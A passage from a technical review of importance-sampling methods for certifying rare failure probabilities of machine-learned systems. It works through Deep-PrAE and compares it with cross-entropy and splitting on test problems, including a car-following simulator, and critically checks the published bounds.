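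The weight of a failing run corrects for the stretch:

$$\frac{p(T(X))}{p(X)}\,J(X), \qquad J(x) = \left(\frac{\gamma}{l}\right)^{\sum_i \kappa_i(x)}\prod_{i \ne m}\left(1 + \frac{\log(\gamma/l)}{\rho\log(1+|x_m|)}\cdot\frac{|x_i|}{1+|x_i|}\right),$$

where $x_m$ is the largest coordinate in absolute value. The factor $J$ measures how much $T$ expands volume near $x$. No two inputs stretch to the same point, so the estimate is unbiased even if the tester has the wrong $\rho$.

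Suppose the input $X$ is a single standard normal variable, failure means $X \ge 4$, and the tester sets $l = 1$ and $\rho = 1$. The sampler then multiplies every draw by 4, so it samples from $N(0,16)$, and 16% of the runs fail. The relative second moment is about 37, so estimating the failure probability to 10% relative error takes about 3,600 runs. The shifted proposal $N(4,1)$ needs about 450, but the tester must know that the failures are on the right. If the tester wrongly sets $\rho = 2$, the sampler multiplies draws by 2 instead of 4, and the relative second moment rises to 91.

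The same stretch also works in the two-tail example, where $N(4,1)$ misses the left tail. All failures have $|x| \ge 3.6$ and importance weights of at most 0.0092. The relative second moment is 22, so about 2,100 runs give 10% relative error. This case falls outside the theory of Deo and Murthy, which assumes that at high thresholds every failure has only non-negative coordinates.

Their other main assumption is that $g(nx)/n^\rho$ converges to a limit function as $n$ grows. A ReLU network satisfies this with $\rho = 1$ if its output grows without bound in some direction. A random forest doesn't, because its output is bounded, which makes the limit zero everywhere. Under these assumptions, and some conditions on the tails of the inputs, Deo and Murthy prove that the estimator is logarithmically efficient. The tester has to know $\rho$ and the exact density of the inputs, but not where the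 failure regions are or how many there are.

This theorem is consistent with the two-system argument because it only concerns the limit of ever higher thresholds. Changing $g$ on any bounded set leaves the limit of $g(nx)/n^\rho$ unchanged, so at one fixed threshold a predictor may satisfy the assumption and still fail on almost any set $A$ that the argument requires. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the growth condition alone does not support an upper bound below about $3 \times 10^{-4}$. The condition gives a tester a reason to expect a good estimate, but a certificate still requires a proof that covers the inputs where failures could lie at the given threshold.

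Deo, Murthy and Sarker later put the same one-parameter family of stretches inside an optimisation procedure, which chooses the parameter adaptively.

### Knowledge of the input distribution

All of these bounds also assume that the tester knows $p$ exactly, and more runs do not correct an error in $p$. Even a small error can greatly change the probability of a rare failure. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the stated one, the probability of $X \ge 4$ is about 4.4 times higher. At a threshold of 6 the factor is 25, and at 8 it is about 280.

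The far tail matters less in some problems. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) studies how cutting off the distribution of each term at some level affects the estimated probability that a sum of $n$ random terms is unusually large. For light-tailed terms, the error is negligible once the cut-off is high enough, and the required level typically grows only logarithmically with $n$. Heavy-tailed terms need a much higher cut-off, because a single huge term can cause the whole event. The result justifies ignoring only the part of the tail beyond the cut-off, so it does not help when the standard deviation is wrong or when a single input beyond 4 is enough to cause a failure.

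Ahn and colleagues replace the single input distribution with all distributions within a 2-Wasserstein distance $\Delta$ of it, and their target is the highest failure probability under any of these. The 2-Wasserstein distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution into the other.

This sounds like a search over infinitely many distributions, but a known duality theorem reduces it to one number. An adversary with a budget of $\Delta^2$ in mean squared distance gains most by moving the safe inputs that are nearest to the failure region $F$. The worst case therefore equals the original probability of an enlarged region, which contains every input within some distance $u$ of $F$. The distance $u$ is the one that spends the whole budget:

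$$E_p\big[\,d(X,F)^2;\ d(X,F) \le u\,\big] = \Delta^2,$$

where $d(X,F)$ is the distance from $X$ to $F$ and the average counts only inputs with $d(X,F) \le u$.

The algorithm draws one set of samples beyond the tangent plane of the enlarged region and uses it first to solve this equation for $u$, then to estimate the probability. Its relative error provably tends to zero as the failure region moves away from the mean. The first test has two standard normal inputs, a wedge-shaped failure region whose tip is at distance $r$ from the mean, and $\Delta = 0.001$. Numerical integration gives the original probabilities for comparison.

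| Distance $r$ | Original probability | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-3}$ | 1.8 |
| 3 | $6.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ | 3.9 |
| 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 20 |
| 5 | $8.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-6}$ | 360 |

With ten million samples at $r = 5$, the 95% margin of error was 0.04% for their method and 20% for plain sampling.

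The ratios grow because the worst-case probability shrinks much more slowly than the original probability. Ahn and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the worst-case probability is at least $\Delta^2/r^2$. Moving a share $\Delta^2/r^2$ of the probability from near the mean over a distance $r$ has a transport cost of exactly $\Delta^2$, however unlikely the failures were originally. So with a fixed radius, the tester can't certify very small probabilities.

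Whether this is a sensible worst case depends on what the tester is unsure about. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.1 is at distance 0.1 from the standard normal. With $\Delta = 0.1$ and failure at $X \ge 4$, the worst case is about 0.0066, which is 210 times the failure probability under the standard normal and nearly 50 times that under the wider normal. The worst distribution puts a lump of probability at the edge of the failure region, which few testers would consider plausible for sensor noise.

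Ahn and colleagues prove asymptotic guarantees for convex failure regions and Gaussian inputs. The duality holds for any region, though, so the dominating-point bound extends to this setting. If half-spaces at distances $\beta_i$ cover the failures, then half-spaces at distances $\beta_i - u$ cover the enlarged region, and the same bound on the weights applies with these shorter distances. A tester can fix $u$ in advance, use a valid lower confidence bound to show that the left-hand side of the equation is at least $\Delta^2$, and then certify an upper bound on the probability of the enlarged region. However, each run must determine whether a failure lies within distance $u$ of the sampled input, which for a neural network requires another call to a solver.

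When only a parameter of $p$ is uncertain, such as a standard deviation between 0.9 and 1.1, the tester can avoid the Wasserstein ball. The outcomes of the runs do not depend on $p$, so the tester can reweight the same runs for each candidate distribution, but the proposal must keep the weights bounded for every candidate. With $N(4,1)$ as the proposal, the weights for a standard deviation of 1.1 grow without limit as $x$ increases, so no finite $B$ exists. Widening the proposal's standard deviation to 1.1 gives a maximum weight of $1.3 \times 10^{-3}$ on the failures with $x \ge 4$.

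## Can a bound be certified when the system is a black box?

A solver can prove where a neural network or a forest may fail, but a tester using a driving simulator can only submit an input and see whether the run ends in a crash. Arief and colleagues developed deep probabilistic accelerated evaluation (Deep-PrAE) for such systems. They enclose the failure region in a larger set, describe that set with a small neural network, and estimate its probability with dominating points. The larger set is at least as probable as failure, so on average the estimate is no lower than the failure probability. To prove that the set contains every failure, they assume orthogonal monotonicity (a failing input still fails when any coordinate rises).

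### A certificate on one side only

An efficiency certificate limits errors in both directions. The relaxed efficiency certificate of Arief and colleagues limits only underestimates. An estimate $\hat\mu_n$ has it if

$$P\big(\hat\mu_n < (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu\big) \le \delta$$

for a number of runs $n$ that is polynomial in $\log(1/\mu)$.

Let $\bar\mu$ be the mean of the estimate, and suppose $\bar\mu \ge \mu$. If $V$ is the variance of a single run divided by $\bar\mu^2$, Chebyshev's inequality gives

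$$P\big(\hat\mu_n < (1-\varepsilon)\mu\big) \le P\big(\hat\mu_n < (1-\varepsilon)\bar\mu\big) \le \frac{V}{n\varepsilon^2}.$$

So $n = V/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ runs are enough. If $V$ is polynomial in $\log(1/\bar\mu)$, then so is $n$, and $\log(1/\bar\mu)$ is at most $\log(1/\mu)$. An upward-biased estimator therefore has the certificate whenever it is efficient for its own mean, even if that mean is far from $\mu$.

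The certificate is easy to obtain. A tester who always reports a failure probability of 1 satisfies it with no runs, because 1 is never below $\mu$ and a constant estimate has no variance. The certificate also gives no specific number of runs, since it leaves the polynomial unspecified. A useful method must therefore also keep $\bar\mu$ close to $\mu$ and provide an upper bound that the tester can compute from the runs.

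### Stage 1: learning a set that contains every failure

The tester runs the system on $n_1$ inputs and labels each run as safe or failing. Any sampler, including the cross-entropy method, can choose the inputs, because a poor choice makes the final bound loose but still valid.

Arief and colleagues assume non-negative inputs, so by monotonicity a safe run at $s$ implies that the box with opposite corners at the origin and $s$ is safe. Gaussian inputs can be negative, so for them the box extends downwards without limit. Let $H$ be the union of the boxes of all safe runs. Every failure lies outside $H$, and $H$ is the largest region whose safety follows from those runs.

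The tester then trains a ReLU network $\hat g$ to separate safe from failing runs, and predicts failure where $\hat g(x) \ge \kappa$. With the usual threshold of 1/2, some of the predicted safe region may lie outside $H$, where failures are possible. Lowering $\kappa$ shrinks the predicted safe region. The tester lowers it only until that region fits inside $H$, which gives

$$\hat\kappa = \min\{\hat g(x) : x \text{ outside } H\}.$$

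A mixed integer program can find this minimum, because $\hat g$ is piecewise linear and "outside $H$" is easy to encode. An input lies outside the box of a safe point $s_i$ if it exceeds $s_i$ in at least one coordinate. With inputs between $-M$ and $M$ and binary variables $z_{ij}$, the constraints are

$$x_j \ge s_{ij} - 2M(1 - z_{ij}), \qquad \sum_j z_{ij} \ge 1 \quad\text{for every safe point } i.$$

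This takes one binary variable per safe point per input dimension, so 10,000 safe points in 15 dimensions need 150,000 variables. The tester can reduce this number by first dropping any safe point that lies inside another's box. The solver does not have to find the exact minimum, because any proven lower limit on it is also a valid threshold, though it makes the bound looser.

### Stage 2: estimating the probability of the larger set

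The predicted failure region, where $\hat g(x) \ge \hat\kappa$, now contains every real failure, and its formula is known. The tester runs the complete search for dominating points on this region, then draws $n_2$ fresh inputs from the Gaussian mixture. Each draw counts as a failure if the network predicts one. This step never calls the simulator, so the tester can use millions of draws.

Arief and colleagues prove that Deep-PrAE has the relaxed certificate with a constant number of Stage 1 runs, provided the system is orthogonally monotone and the predicted region meets the conditions for the mixture to be efficient. One of those conditions in their 2021 preprint was that the region itself be monotone, which ordinary training does not ensure. The journal version in *Operations Research* removes this condition. The proof in its supplement, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling*, requires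 only that the region contain a small cube just above its nearest point, with some growth conditions on that point.

Like the proof for a known neural network, the new proof gives a maximum weight $B$ for the mixture, and Maurer's inequality then gives an upper limit $U$ on $\bar\mu$. Since $\mu \le \bar\mu$, $U$ also bounds the failure probability at confidence $1-\delta$, for any number of runs. Stage 1 uses none of $\delta$ because, under monotonicity, the larger set contains every failure regardless of the sample. But a tester who trains several networks and reports the smallest bound has to divide $\delta$ among the bounds.

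A tester who can run the simulator more times can get a better estimate by running the real system on the Stage 2 draws and counting only real failures. Every real failure lies in the predicted region, so the same $B$ still holds, and the estimate is now unbiased for $\mu$ itself.

### Three safe points in two dimensions

Take two standard normal inputs and a system that fails when either one reaches 5. Its failure probability is $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$. The tester doesn't know this, but assumes monotonicity and has seen safe runs at $(2,4.8)$, $(4,4)$ and $(4.8,2)$. The boxes below these points cover most of the plane. An input outside all three satisfies at least one of these conditions:

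- $x_2 > 4.8$
- $x_1 > 2$ and $x_2 > 4$
- $x_1 > 4$ and $x_2 > 2$
- $x_1 > 4.8$

This staircase-shaped region has probability $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$, so three safe runs are enough to prove, with no sampling error, that $\mu$ is at most $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$. This bound is about five times the true value.

Now suppose the trained network is

$$\hat g(x) = \max(x_1 - 1,\,0) + \max(x_2 - 1,\,0).$$

With a threshold of 5, $\hat g$ would classify $(0, 5.5)$ as safe, although that input fails. Outside the boxes, $\hat g$ is smallest on the edges of the staircase. Its value is 4 at the corners $(2,4)$ and $(4,2)$, and 3.8 where one input is 4.8 and the other is at most 1, so $\hat\kappa = 3.8$. The region $\hat g(x) \ge 3.8$ has dominating points $(2.9,2.9)$, $(4.8,0)$ and $(0,4.8)$.

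| | Staircase region | Network with $\hat\kappa = 3.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Probability $\bar\mu$ | $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Ratio to the true $\mu$ | 5 | 38 |
| Dominating points | 4 | 3 |
| Maximum weight $B$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $B/\bar\mu$ | 37 | 11 |
| Runs so that the estimate is at most 10% below $\bar\mu$ (95% confidence) | 22,000 | 6,700 |

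The values of $B$ assume shares proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2}$. If 10,000 draws from the network's mixture give an estimate equal to $\bar\mu$, Maurer's upper bound is $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$. More draws would lower it only to $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$. If the tester instead runs the real system on those 10,000 draws and the estimate equals $\mu$, the bound is $9.4 \times 10^{-7}$, less than twice the true value.

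### Using the boxes without a network

Arief and colleagues use the name "lazy learner" for the method that skips the classifier and treats everything outside $H$ as a failure. Given the same safe runs, it is never more conservative than the network, because the tuned network's failure region must contain everything outside $H$. In the example, the network's probability is seven times higher than the lazy learner's.

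The disadvantage is that there can be many dominating points, because each additional safe run can add a corner to the staircase, and each corner may need its own Gaussian. With two independent inputs, the tester can calculate the staircase's probability directly, but this becomes impractical with many inputs and thousands of boxes.

*Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* includes a worst case, new in the journal version. The failures are the inputs with non-negative coordinates beyond a straight line at distance $\gamma$ from the mean, so the true region needs only one dominating point. Suppose, however, that the boxes happen to fill the quarter-disc of radius $\gamma - \epsilon$ and stay inside the one of radius $\gamma$. The complement then bulges towards the mean in every direction, and the lazy learner needs at least

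$$\left\lfloor \frac{\pi}{6\arccos\frac{\gamma-\epsilon}{\gamma}} \right\rfloor$$

dominating points. At $\gamma = 4$ this is 7 for $\epsilon = 0.01$ and 23 for $\epsilon = 0.001$, and it grows without limit as the boxes fill the disc more closely. With enough Stage 1 runs, such a pattern has positive probability, though the proof doesn't show that it is common.

For a ReLU network with $m$ hidden units, the supplement proves that there are at most $2^m$ dominating points. This limit is about a million for 20 units, so it is useful mainly because it does not grow with the number of Stage 1 runs. A smaller network gives a simpler region and a search that takes less computation, but it usually fits the boundary less closely.

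### How conservative is the larger set?

Since reporting 1 satisfies the relaxed certificate, the value of the method depends on how much safe territory the larger set includes. Arief and colleagues bound this amount by comparing the trained network $\hat g$ with $g^*$, the best network of the chosen architecture, the one a tester would get from unlimited data. Stage 1 inputs come from a density $q$ on the cube $[0,M]^d$ that stays above some $q_l > 0$ on its support. In the form given in the supplement, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of $q$ that lies in the predicted failure region but is actually safe is at most

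$$\frac{R(g^*) + 2\sup_g |R_{n_1}(g) - R(g)|}{h\big(\kappa^* - t\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{Lip}(g^*) - \|\hat g - g^*\|_\infty\big)},$$

$$t = 3\left(\frac{\ln(n_1 q_l) + d\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{n_1 q_l}\right)^{1/d}.$$

Here $R(g)$ is the expected training loss of a network $g$, and $R_{n_1}(g)$ is its average loss on the Stage 1 data. The numerator is small if the architecture can represent the failure region well and the data are enough to identify a good network. In the denominator, $\kappa^*$ is the lowest score that $g^*$ gives to a real failure, $\mathrm{Lip}(g^*)$ is the most its score can change per unit of distance, and the last term is the largest difference between the two networks' scores. The function $h(\kappa)$ is the least loss a network can incur by giving a safe input a score of $\kappa$ or more, which is $\kappa^2$ for squared loss.

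With probability at least $1-\delta$, every input that stays safe when all its coordinates rise by $t$ lies in some box, so a smaller $t$ means the boxes come closer to the failure boundary. For uniform sampling on a cube of side 1, with $n_1 = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 5\%$, $t$ is 0.10 for two inputs, 0.78 for five and 1.53 for ten. The bound is useless when $t$ exceeds 1, the side of the cube. If $g^*$ gives some input in the cube a score of 0 and every failure a score of at least $\kappa^*$, it changes by at least $\kappa^*$ over a distance of at most $\sqrt{d}$, the cube's diagonal. Then $t\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{Lip}(g^*)$ is at least $t\kappa^*$, which makes the argument of $h$ negative when $t > 1$. For ten inputs, bringing $t$ below 1 takes about a million runs.

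A larger network can lower $R(g^*)$ but may also have a larger $\mathrm{Lip}(g^*)$. According to the supplement, bounding both at once seems to be an open problem. The supplement includes a proof of a simpler bound for the lazy learner that involves only $q$, $t$ and the geometry of the cube. With two inputs and 10,000 uniform runs, at most 15% of the square is safe but outside the boxes.

Both theorems measure the excess under the Stage 1 density $q$, but the tester cares about the excess under the input distribution $p$. The two can differ greatly because the Gaussian density rises steeply towards the mean. Moving a flat boundary inwards from 4 standard deviations to 3.5 adds only a thin strip to the region beyond the boundary but multiplies that region's probability by 7.3.

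With a boundary at distance $\gamma$, moving it inwards by a small distance $s$ multiplies the failure probability by about $e^{\gamma s}$. To keep $\bar\mu$ within a constant factor of $\mu$, the boxes must therefore come within about $1/\gamma$ of the boundary. If the Stage 1 inputs are spread evenly over a cube whose side is proportional to $\gamma$, this takes on the order of $\gamma^{2d}$ runs. That is polynomial in $\log(1/\mu)$, but with $d = 10$ and $\gamma = 4$ it is about $10^{12}$. Concentrating the Stage 1 runs near the boundary reduces the number. A constant number of runs is enough for the relaxed certificate, but then $\bar\mu/\mu$ can grow without limit as the failure becomes rarer.

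### A matching lower estimate

Under the same assumption, if $x$ fails, every input with all coordinates at least as large also fails, so the union of these upward boxes lies inside the failure region. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* defines a lower-bound certificate, which requires $P(\hat\mu_n > (1+\varepsilon)\mu) \le \delta$ with a polynomial number of runs. To obtain it, the tester raises the network's threshold until the predicted failure region fits inside the upward boxes, then carries out Stage 2 as before.

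In the two-dimensional example, failing runs at $(5.1,1)$ and $(1,5.1)$ prove that $\mu$ is at least $5.4 \times 10^{-8}$. Adding the three safe runs gives an upper bound of $3.0 \times 10^{-6}$. The gap between the bounds indicates how much additional Stage 1 runs could tighten them. A lower bound alone does not require monotonicity, because Markov's inequality gives one from any weighted runs of the real system.

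### A failure pocket inside a safe box

Suppose the system in the example also fails on a small square with opposite corners at $(1,1)$ and $(1.1,1.1)$. The square lies in the box below $(4,4)$, so the method treats it as safe. But an input falls in the square with probability $5.3 \times 10^{-4}$, which is about 180 times the bound from the three boxes and 24 times the bound from the network. Such a small square can raise the failure probability this much because it lies near the mean, where inputs are common.

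Stage 1 might not find the pocket, because a thousand uniform runs on the square $[0,6]^2$ all miss it with probability 76%. Stage 2 cannot find it by evaluating only the network. If the tester runs the real system on 10,000 Stage 2 draws, there is about a 38% chance that at least one lands in the pocket, and a failure inside a box disproves the assumption.

Monotonicity is also hard to test by comparing pairs of runs. A pair can contradict it only if a safe input is at least as large as a failing one in every coordinate. For two independent draws with 15 independent coordinates, the chance that one is at least as large as the other in every coordinate is $2^{-14}$, or one in 16,384. Even if no pair contradicts the assumption, there may be a pocket of failures between the sampled points. As with any unknown failure region, safe runs alone can bound its probability no better than plain sampling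 does.

Arief and colleagues tested the monotonicity assumption on a driving example, in which a car follows a lead vehicle whose 15 random actions are the inputs. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling* plots the crash region for each pair of the first five actions. The regions look monotone in all the plots, and the supplement cites this as support for using the method. The crashes are not in the upper right corner, where the method needs them, but reversing the axes fixes this. The plots cover 10 of the 105 possible pairs, each at one setting of the other actions, so nearly all combinations of actions remain unexamined. There is also some reason to doubt the assumption here, because a lead car that brakes gently early on makes the follower slow down, which might make a later hard stop less dangerous.

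In the conference paper, Arief and colleagues argue that monotonicity is natural for rare events, since an input more extreme than a failing one will usually fail too. The failure boundary can still have a complicated shape. When failure is not monotone in the raw inputs, they suggest mapping the inputs to a latent space, a transformed set of variables in which it is. To keep the certificate valid, the tester would need to prove monotonicity in the new variables and know their exact distribution, and a learned mapping does not automatically provide either.

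The supplement proves that one transformation, quantile matching, preserves orthogonal monotonicity. Quantile matching turns independent continuous inputs into standard normal ones. It does not preserve piecewise linearity, but this causes no difficulty in Deep-PrAE because the tester trains the network on the transformed inputs. The method can therefore handle heavy-tailed inputs such as Pareto variables, with the same quadratic optimisation problems as in the Gaussian case.

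The journal version also relaxes the assumption to allow holes, which are safe inputs surrounded by failures. The box of a safe run inside a hole would include failures. According to the proofs in the supplement, the fix is to discard every safe run that is at least as large as some failing run in all coordinates. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over Stage 1, the remaining boxes then contain no failures, provided each hole lies deep enough inside the failure region. The required depth is proportional to $t$, so it shrinks as Stage 1 grows. The error probability of Stage 1 must now be added to that of Stage 2.

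This extension does not cover an isolated failure pocket near the mean. Such a pocket turns all safe inputs above it into a hole that reaches the edge of the enlarged region. In the example, the input $(1,3)$ is in the hole, but lowering both its coordinates by any amount takes it outside, so the depth condition fails however many runs the tester makes. If a Stage 1 run hits the pocket, the rule discards all three safe runs because each exceeds $(1.1,1.1)$ in both coordinates. No boxes remain, so the only valid upper bound is 1.

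## How did the black-box method perform in tests?

Arief and colleagues compared Deep-PrAE with plain sampling and two general-purpose methods, cross-entropy and adaptive multilevel splitting. The general-purpose methods work on any system whose output shows how close each run came to failure, and they do not assume monotonicity, but they have no efficiency certificate.

### The cross-entropy method

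The tester chooses a family of proposals, such as all Gaussians, and searches it for the member closest to the ideal proposal $q^*$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence. Since nobody can sample from $q^*$ directly, the search uses a series of rising thresholds $\gamma_1 < \gamma_2 < \dots < \gamma$. At each threshold, the tester draws inputs from the current proposal, keeps those whose output exceeds it, and refits the proposal to the kept inputs, weighted by their likelihood ratios. For a Gaussian family, refitting means computing the weighted mean and covariance of the kept inputs.

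Even a perfect fit can miss failures if the family of proposals is too simple. In the two-tail example, where failures lie above 4 and below $-3.6$, the ideal proposal has mean $-2.5$. If the family contains only normal distributions with variance 1, its best member is $N(-2.5,1)$, which draws a value above 4 about four times in 100 billion runs. The estimate therefore misses the upper tail and is 17% too low. If the family also allows other variances, its best member has a standard deviation of 3 and reaches both tails.

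The fit can also go wrong by chance. If the draws at an early level contain extreme inputs on one side only, the next proposal moves to that side and may never move back. Arief and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Tuffin and Ridder on the efficiency of proposals with fitted parameters, but they think the usual repeated refitting is hard to certify.

### Adaptive multilevel splitting

Splitting, also known as subset simulation, avoids likelihood ratios. It writes the failure probability as a product of larger probabilities,

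$$\mu = P(g(X) \ge \gamma_1)\prod_{k=2}^{K} P\big(g(X) \ge \gamma_k \mid g(X) \ge \gamma_{k-1}\big), \qquad \gamma_K = \gamma,$$

so that a probability of $10^{-9}$ becomes, for example, nine factors of 0.1. The tester starts with ordinary draws and keeps the most extreme tenth, which sets the first threshold. Copies of the survivors refill the population, and each copy then takes small random steps. A Metropolis–Hastings rule accepts or rejects each step so that the population keeps the right distribution above the threshold. The cycle repeats until the threshold reaches $\gamma$.

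According to Arief and colleagues, earlier work proves that the estimate is unbiased and asymptotically normal. It is also almost asymptotically optimal if the tester can draw independent inputs from each conditional distribution. In practice the random steps replace those draws, so the variance depends on how quickly the steps spread the copies out. Arief and colleagues knew of no efficiency proof that includes the steps. If all surviving copies are in one group of failures, small steps rarely cross the safe inputs between groups, so the estimate omits the other groups.

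### Two tests with a known answer

The first test has two independent normal inputs, each with mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5. A function built from sigmoids defines the failure region, which has two dominating points. The rarity parameter $\gamma$ runs from 1 to 2. At $\gamma = 1.8$ the failure probability is $4.1 \times 10^{-24}$, about the chance that a normal variable falls at least ten standard deviations above its mean. Arief and colleagues knew the region's formula, so they computed reference values by sampling from a suitable mixture with 50,000 runs. Deep-PrAE was given 30,000 runs, 10,000 of them for Stage 1.

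The supplement, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling*, adds a test with six inputs, three exponential and three heavy-tailed generalised Pareto. The system fails when their sum exceeds 140. The failure probability was estimated from 100 million plain runs as $1.23 \times 10^{-5}$, accurate to about 3%. Deep-PrAE converted the inputs to normal variables and trained its classifier on 5,000 uniform Stage 1 runs. The comparison used 500,000 runs in total.

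| Method | Two inputs | Six inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | about 50% too low with one Gaussian | 66% too low |
| Splitting | 30–40% too low | 48% too low |
| Deep-PrAE upper bound | above the true value | 44% above the true value |

In the first test, the single Gaussian covered only one of the two dominating points, so its estimate missed half the failure probability. Its reported relative error was still below 5% for $\gamma < 2$, as the under-estimation theorem predicts. Cross-entropy with a mixture of two Gaussians was accurate, but a tester with only black-box access would not know that two components are enough.

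Deep-PrAE took its Stage 1 data from the same single-Gaussian sampler, but its upper bound was still valid because, under monotonicity, a safe run's box cannot contain a failure. When Arief and colleagues ran the real system on the Stage 2 draws and counted only real failures, the estimate was as good as the one from the two-Gaussian mixture.

At $\gamma = 2$, the reported relative error is above 500% for the lazy learner, which treats everything outside the boxes as a failure, and about 40% for Deep-PrAE. These percentages are safest to use only for ranking the two methods. For non-negative outputs, the standard error of an average cannot exceed the average, so the 500% must be on some other scale.

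In the six-input test, the 44% excess is modest for a certified bound, but plain sampling would not do much worse. Half a million plain runs produce about six failures on average. With six failures, the exact 95% upper limit is $2.4 \times 10^{-5}$, or 1.9 times the true value, and it requires no assumption about the failure region. The test shows that Deep-PrAE can handle heavy-tailed inputs, but the event was too common for a large advantage over plain sampling to appear.

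### A ten-step random walk

Another test in the supplement uses a random walk of ten independent normal steps, where failure means the running sum exceeds 11 at any point. Stage 1 drew its runs uniformly from the cube $[-4,4]^{10}$, and the classifier had four hidden layers with 22 units in total. With 30,000 runs in total, every version of Deep-PrAE overestimated the failure probability, by a factor of at most 2.5. The relative errors were below 5%, compared with 15% for plain sampling after a million runs. The least conservative version used 17,500 runs in Stage 1.

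These bounds are too tight to follow from the boxes. Inputs whose ten coordinates are all positive have probability $2^{-10}$, or about $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$. A box covers such an input only if it belongs to a safe run whose coordinates are also all positive, and the coordinates of such a run must sum to at most 11. A uniform draw from the cube meets both conditions about once in 170,000 runs. With 17,500 runs, there is a 90% chance that none does, and the learned region must then include every input whose coordinates are all positive.

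A certified bound would then be at least $9.8 \times 10^{-4}$. The 15% error of plain sampling implies a true probability of about $4 \times 10^{-5}$, or lower if the figure is a squared error, so 2.5 times the true value is at most about $10^{-4}$. Unless Stage 1 included runs that the supplement doesn't describe, the classifier's safe region can't have fitted inside the boxes as the algorithm requires. Tuning the threshold only until the classifier caught every sampled failure could produce bounds this tight, but the classifier could still miss failures between the samples. The estimates exceeded the true value in this test, but the certificate doesn't explain why.

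### The car-following test

The most realistic test simulates an automated car behind a human-driven one for 60 seconds. The lead driver changes acceleration every four seconds, which gives 15 Gaussian inputs, and a crash occurs if the gap between the cars becomes negative. The following car uses the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula from traffic simulation. If $v$ is its speed in metres per second, $s$ the gap in metres and $\Delta v$ the speed at which it is closing in, its acceleration is

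$$\max\left\{a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{30}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\,-a\right\}, \qquad s^* = 2 + 1.5\,v + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{1.67\,a}}.$$

The limit on both acceleration and braking is $a = 2\gamma$. At $\gamma = 1$ the car can brake at no more than 2 m/s², barely above the model's comfortable braking rate of 1.67 m/s². If both cars travel steadily at 20 m/s, the formula gives a gap of 36 metres. If the lead car then brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 50 metres. The follower needs 100 metres to stop even if it brakes fully at once, but it has only 86 (the gap plus the lead car's stopping distance), so it crashes.

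The supplement's sample crash also happens because the lead car slows faster than the follower can. The model has no steering, other lanes, sensor errors or reaction delay, so it is a poor guide to how often a real automated car crashes, though it is a fair test of a sampler in 15 dimensions.

With 10,000 runs, plain sampling produced no crash at any setting. The single-Gaussian cross-entropy method and splitting gave stable estimates, but cross-entropy with 64 Gaussians and the version of Deep-PrAE that counts only real crashes gave higher ones. Arief and colleagues conclude that the first two methods' estimates were too low. The inference is sound, because an unbiased, non-negative estimate is rarely far too high but can easily be far too low. However, the comparison doesn't establish the true crash probability, and nobody computed a reference value for this test.

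The driving test is weaker evidence for the certificate than the random walk and the six-input sum. In those two tests, monotonicity follows from the formula, and the true value confirms that the bound is high enough. For the driving test, the only evidence for monotonicity is two-dimensional plots, and no true value is available to check whether the bound is too low.

The search found 42 dominating points for the classifier and 5,644 for the lazy learner at $\gamma = 1$, and took four times as long for the lazy learner. With 10,000 runs, a mixture of 5,644 components gets fewer than two draws per component on average. Deep-PrAE's relative error was about a third of the lazy learner's.

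### The claimed saving

For a crash rate of $10^{-8}$ at $\gamma = 1$, Arief and colleagues state that Deep-PrAE reaches a relative error of 1% with 1,000 runs in about 400 seconds, while plain sampling takes 3.7 months. They do not show how they calculated the 3.7 months. If the 1% is the variance divided by the squared mean, as in their definition, the standard error is 10%, and plain sampling needs $10^{10}$ runs to reach it. Finishing that many runs in 3.7 months requires each run to take about a millisecond. At that speed, Deep-PrAE's 1,000 runs take one second, so nearly all of the 400 seconds must go into other steps, such as training the classifier and finding the dominating points.

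If the 400 seconds were spent on the runs themselves, each run took 0.4 seconds. Plain sampling could then do only 24 million runs in 3.7 months, with about a one-in-five chance that any of them would crash. It would need more than a century to reach the same accuracy.

The comparison is between estimates of two different quantities, because plain sampling estimates the crash probability, while the 1,000 runs estimate the probability of the learned region, which may be many times larger.

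### Why was the lazy learner's bound higher?

Arief and colleagues describe the Deep-PrAE bounds for the driving test as tighter than the lazy learner's, "$10^{-2}$ vs $10^{-6}$ in general", which presumably means that the lazy learner's upper bound was around $10^{-2}$ and Deep-PrAE's around $10^{-6}$. But the lazy learner is a weak baseline, since 10,000 plain runs without a crash already certify an upper bound of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ with 95% confidence. In the two-input test, too, the lazy learner's upper bound was up to a hundred times higher than Deep-PrAE's.

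The algorithm should give the opposite order, because the tuned classifier's failure region contains the lazy learner's when both use the same safe runs. Arief and colleagues blame the lazy learner's many redundant dominating points, but these affect the variance of its estimate, not its mean. Noise is unlikely to explain the order, because an unbiased, non-negative estimate exceeds 100 times its mean at most 1% of the time.

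One possible explanation is that the lazy learner used fewer safe runs. The conference paper suggests dropping some at random to make the optimisation problems smaller, which keeps a bound valid but raises it. The other explanation is that the classifier's threshold was not low enough, as the random-walk figures also suggest. In that case, monotonicity supports the lazy learner's larger number, and the certificate doesn't cover the published Deep-PrAE bounds.

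The tests still support the narrower claim that cross-entropy and splitting can give estimates that are far too low without any warning. Whether Deep-PrAE gives tight certified bounds in ten or more dimensions depends on the tuning step. Arief and colleagues supply code and data with the journal version, so other researchers can check that step by searching for an input that lies outside every box but that the tuned classifier labels safe. One such input would show that the threshold is too high.

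## Do learned proposals for driving systems and language models carry such guarantees?

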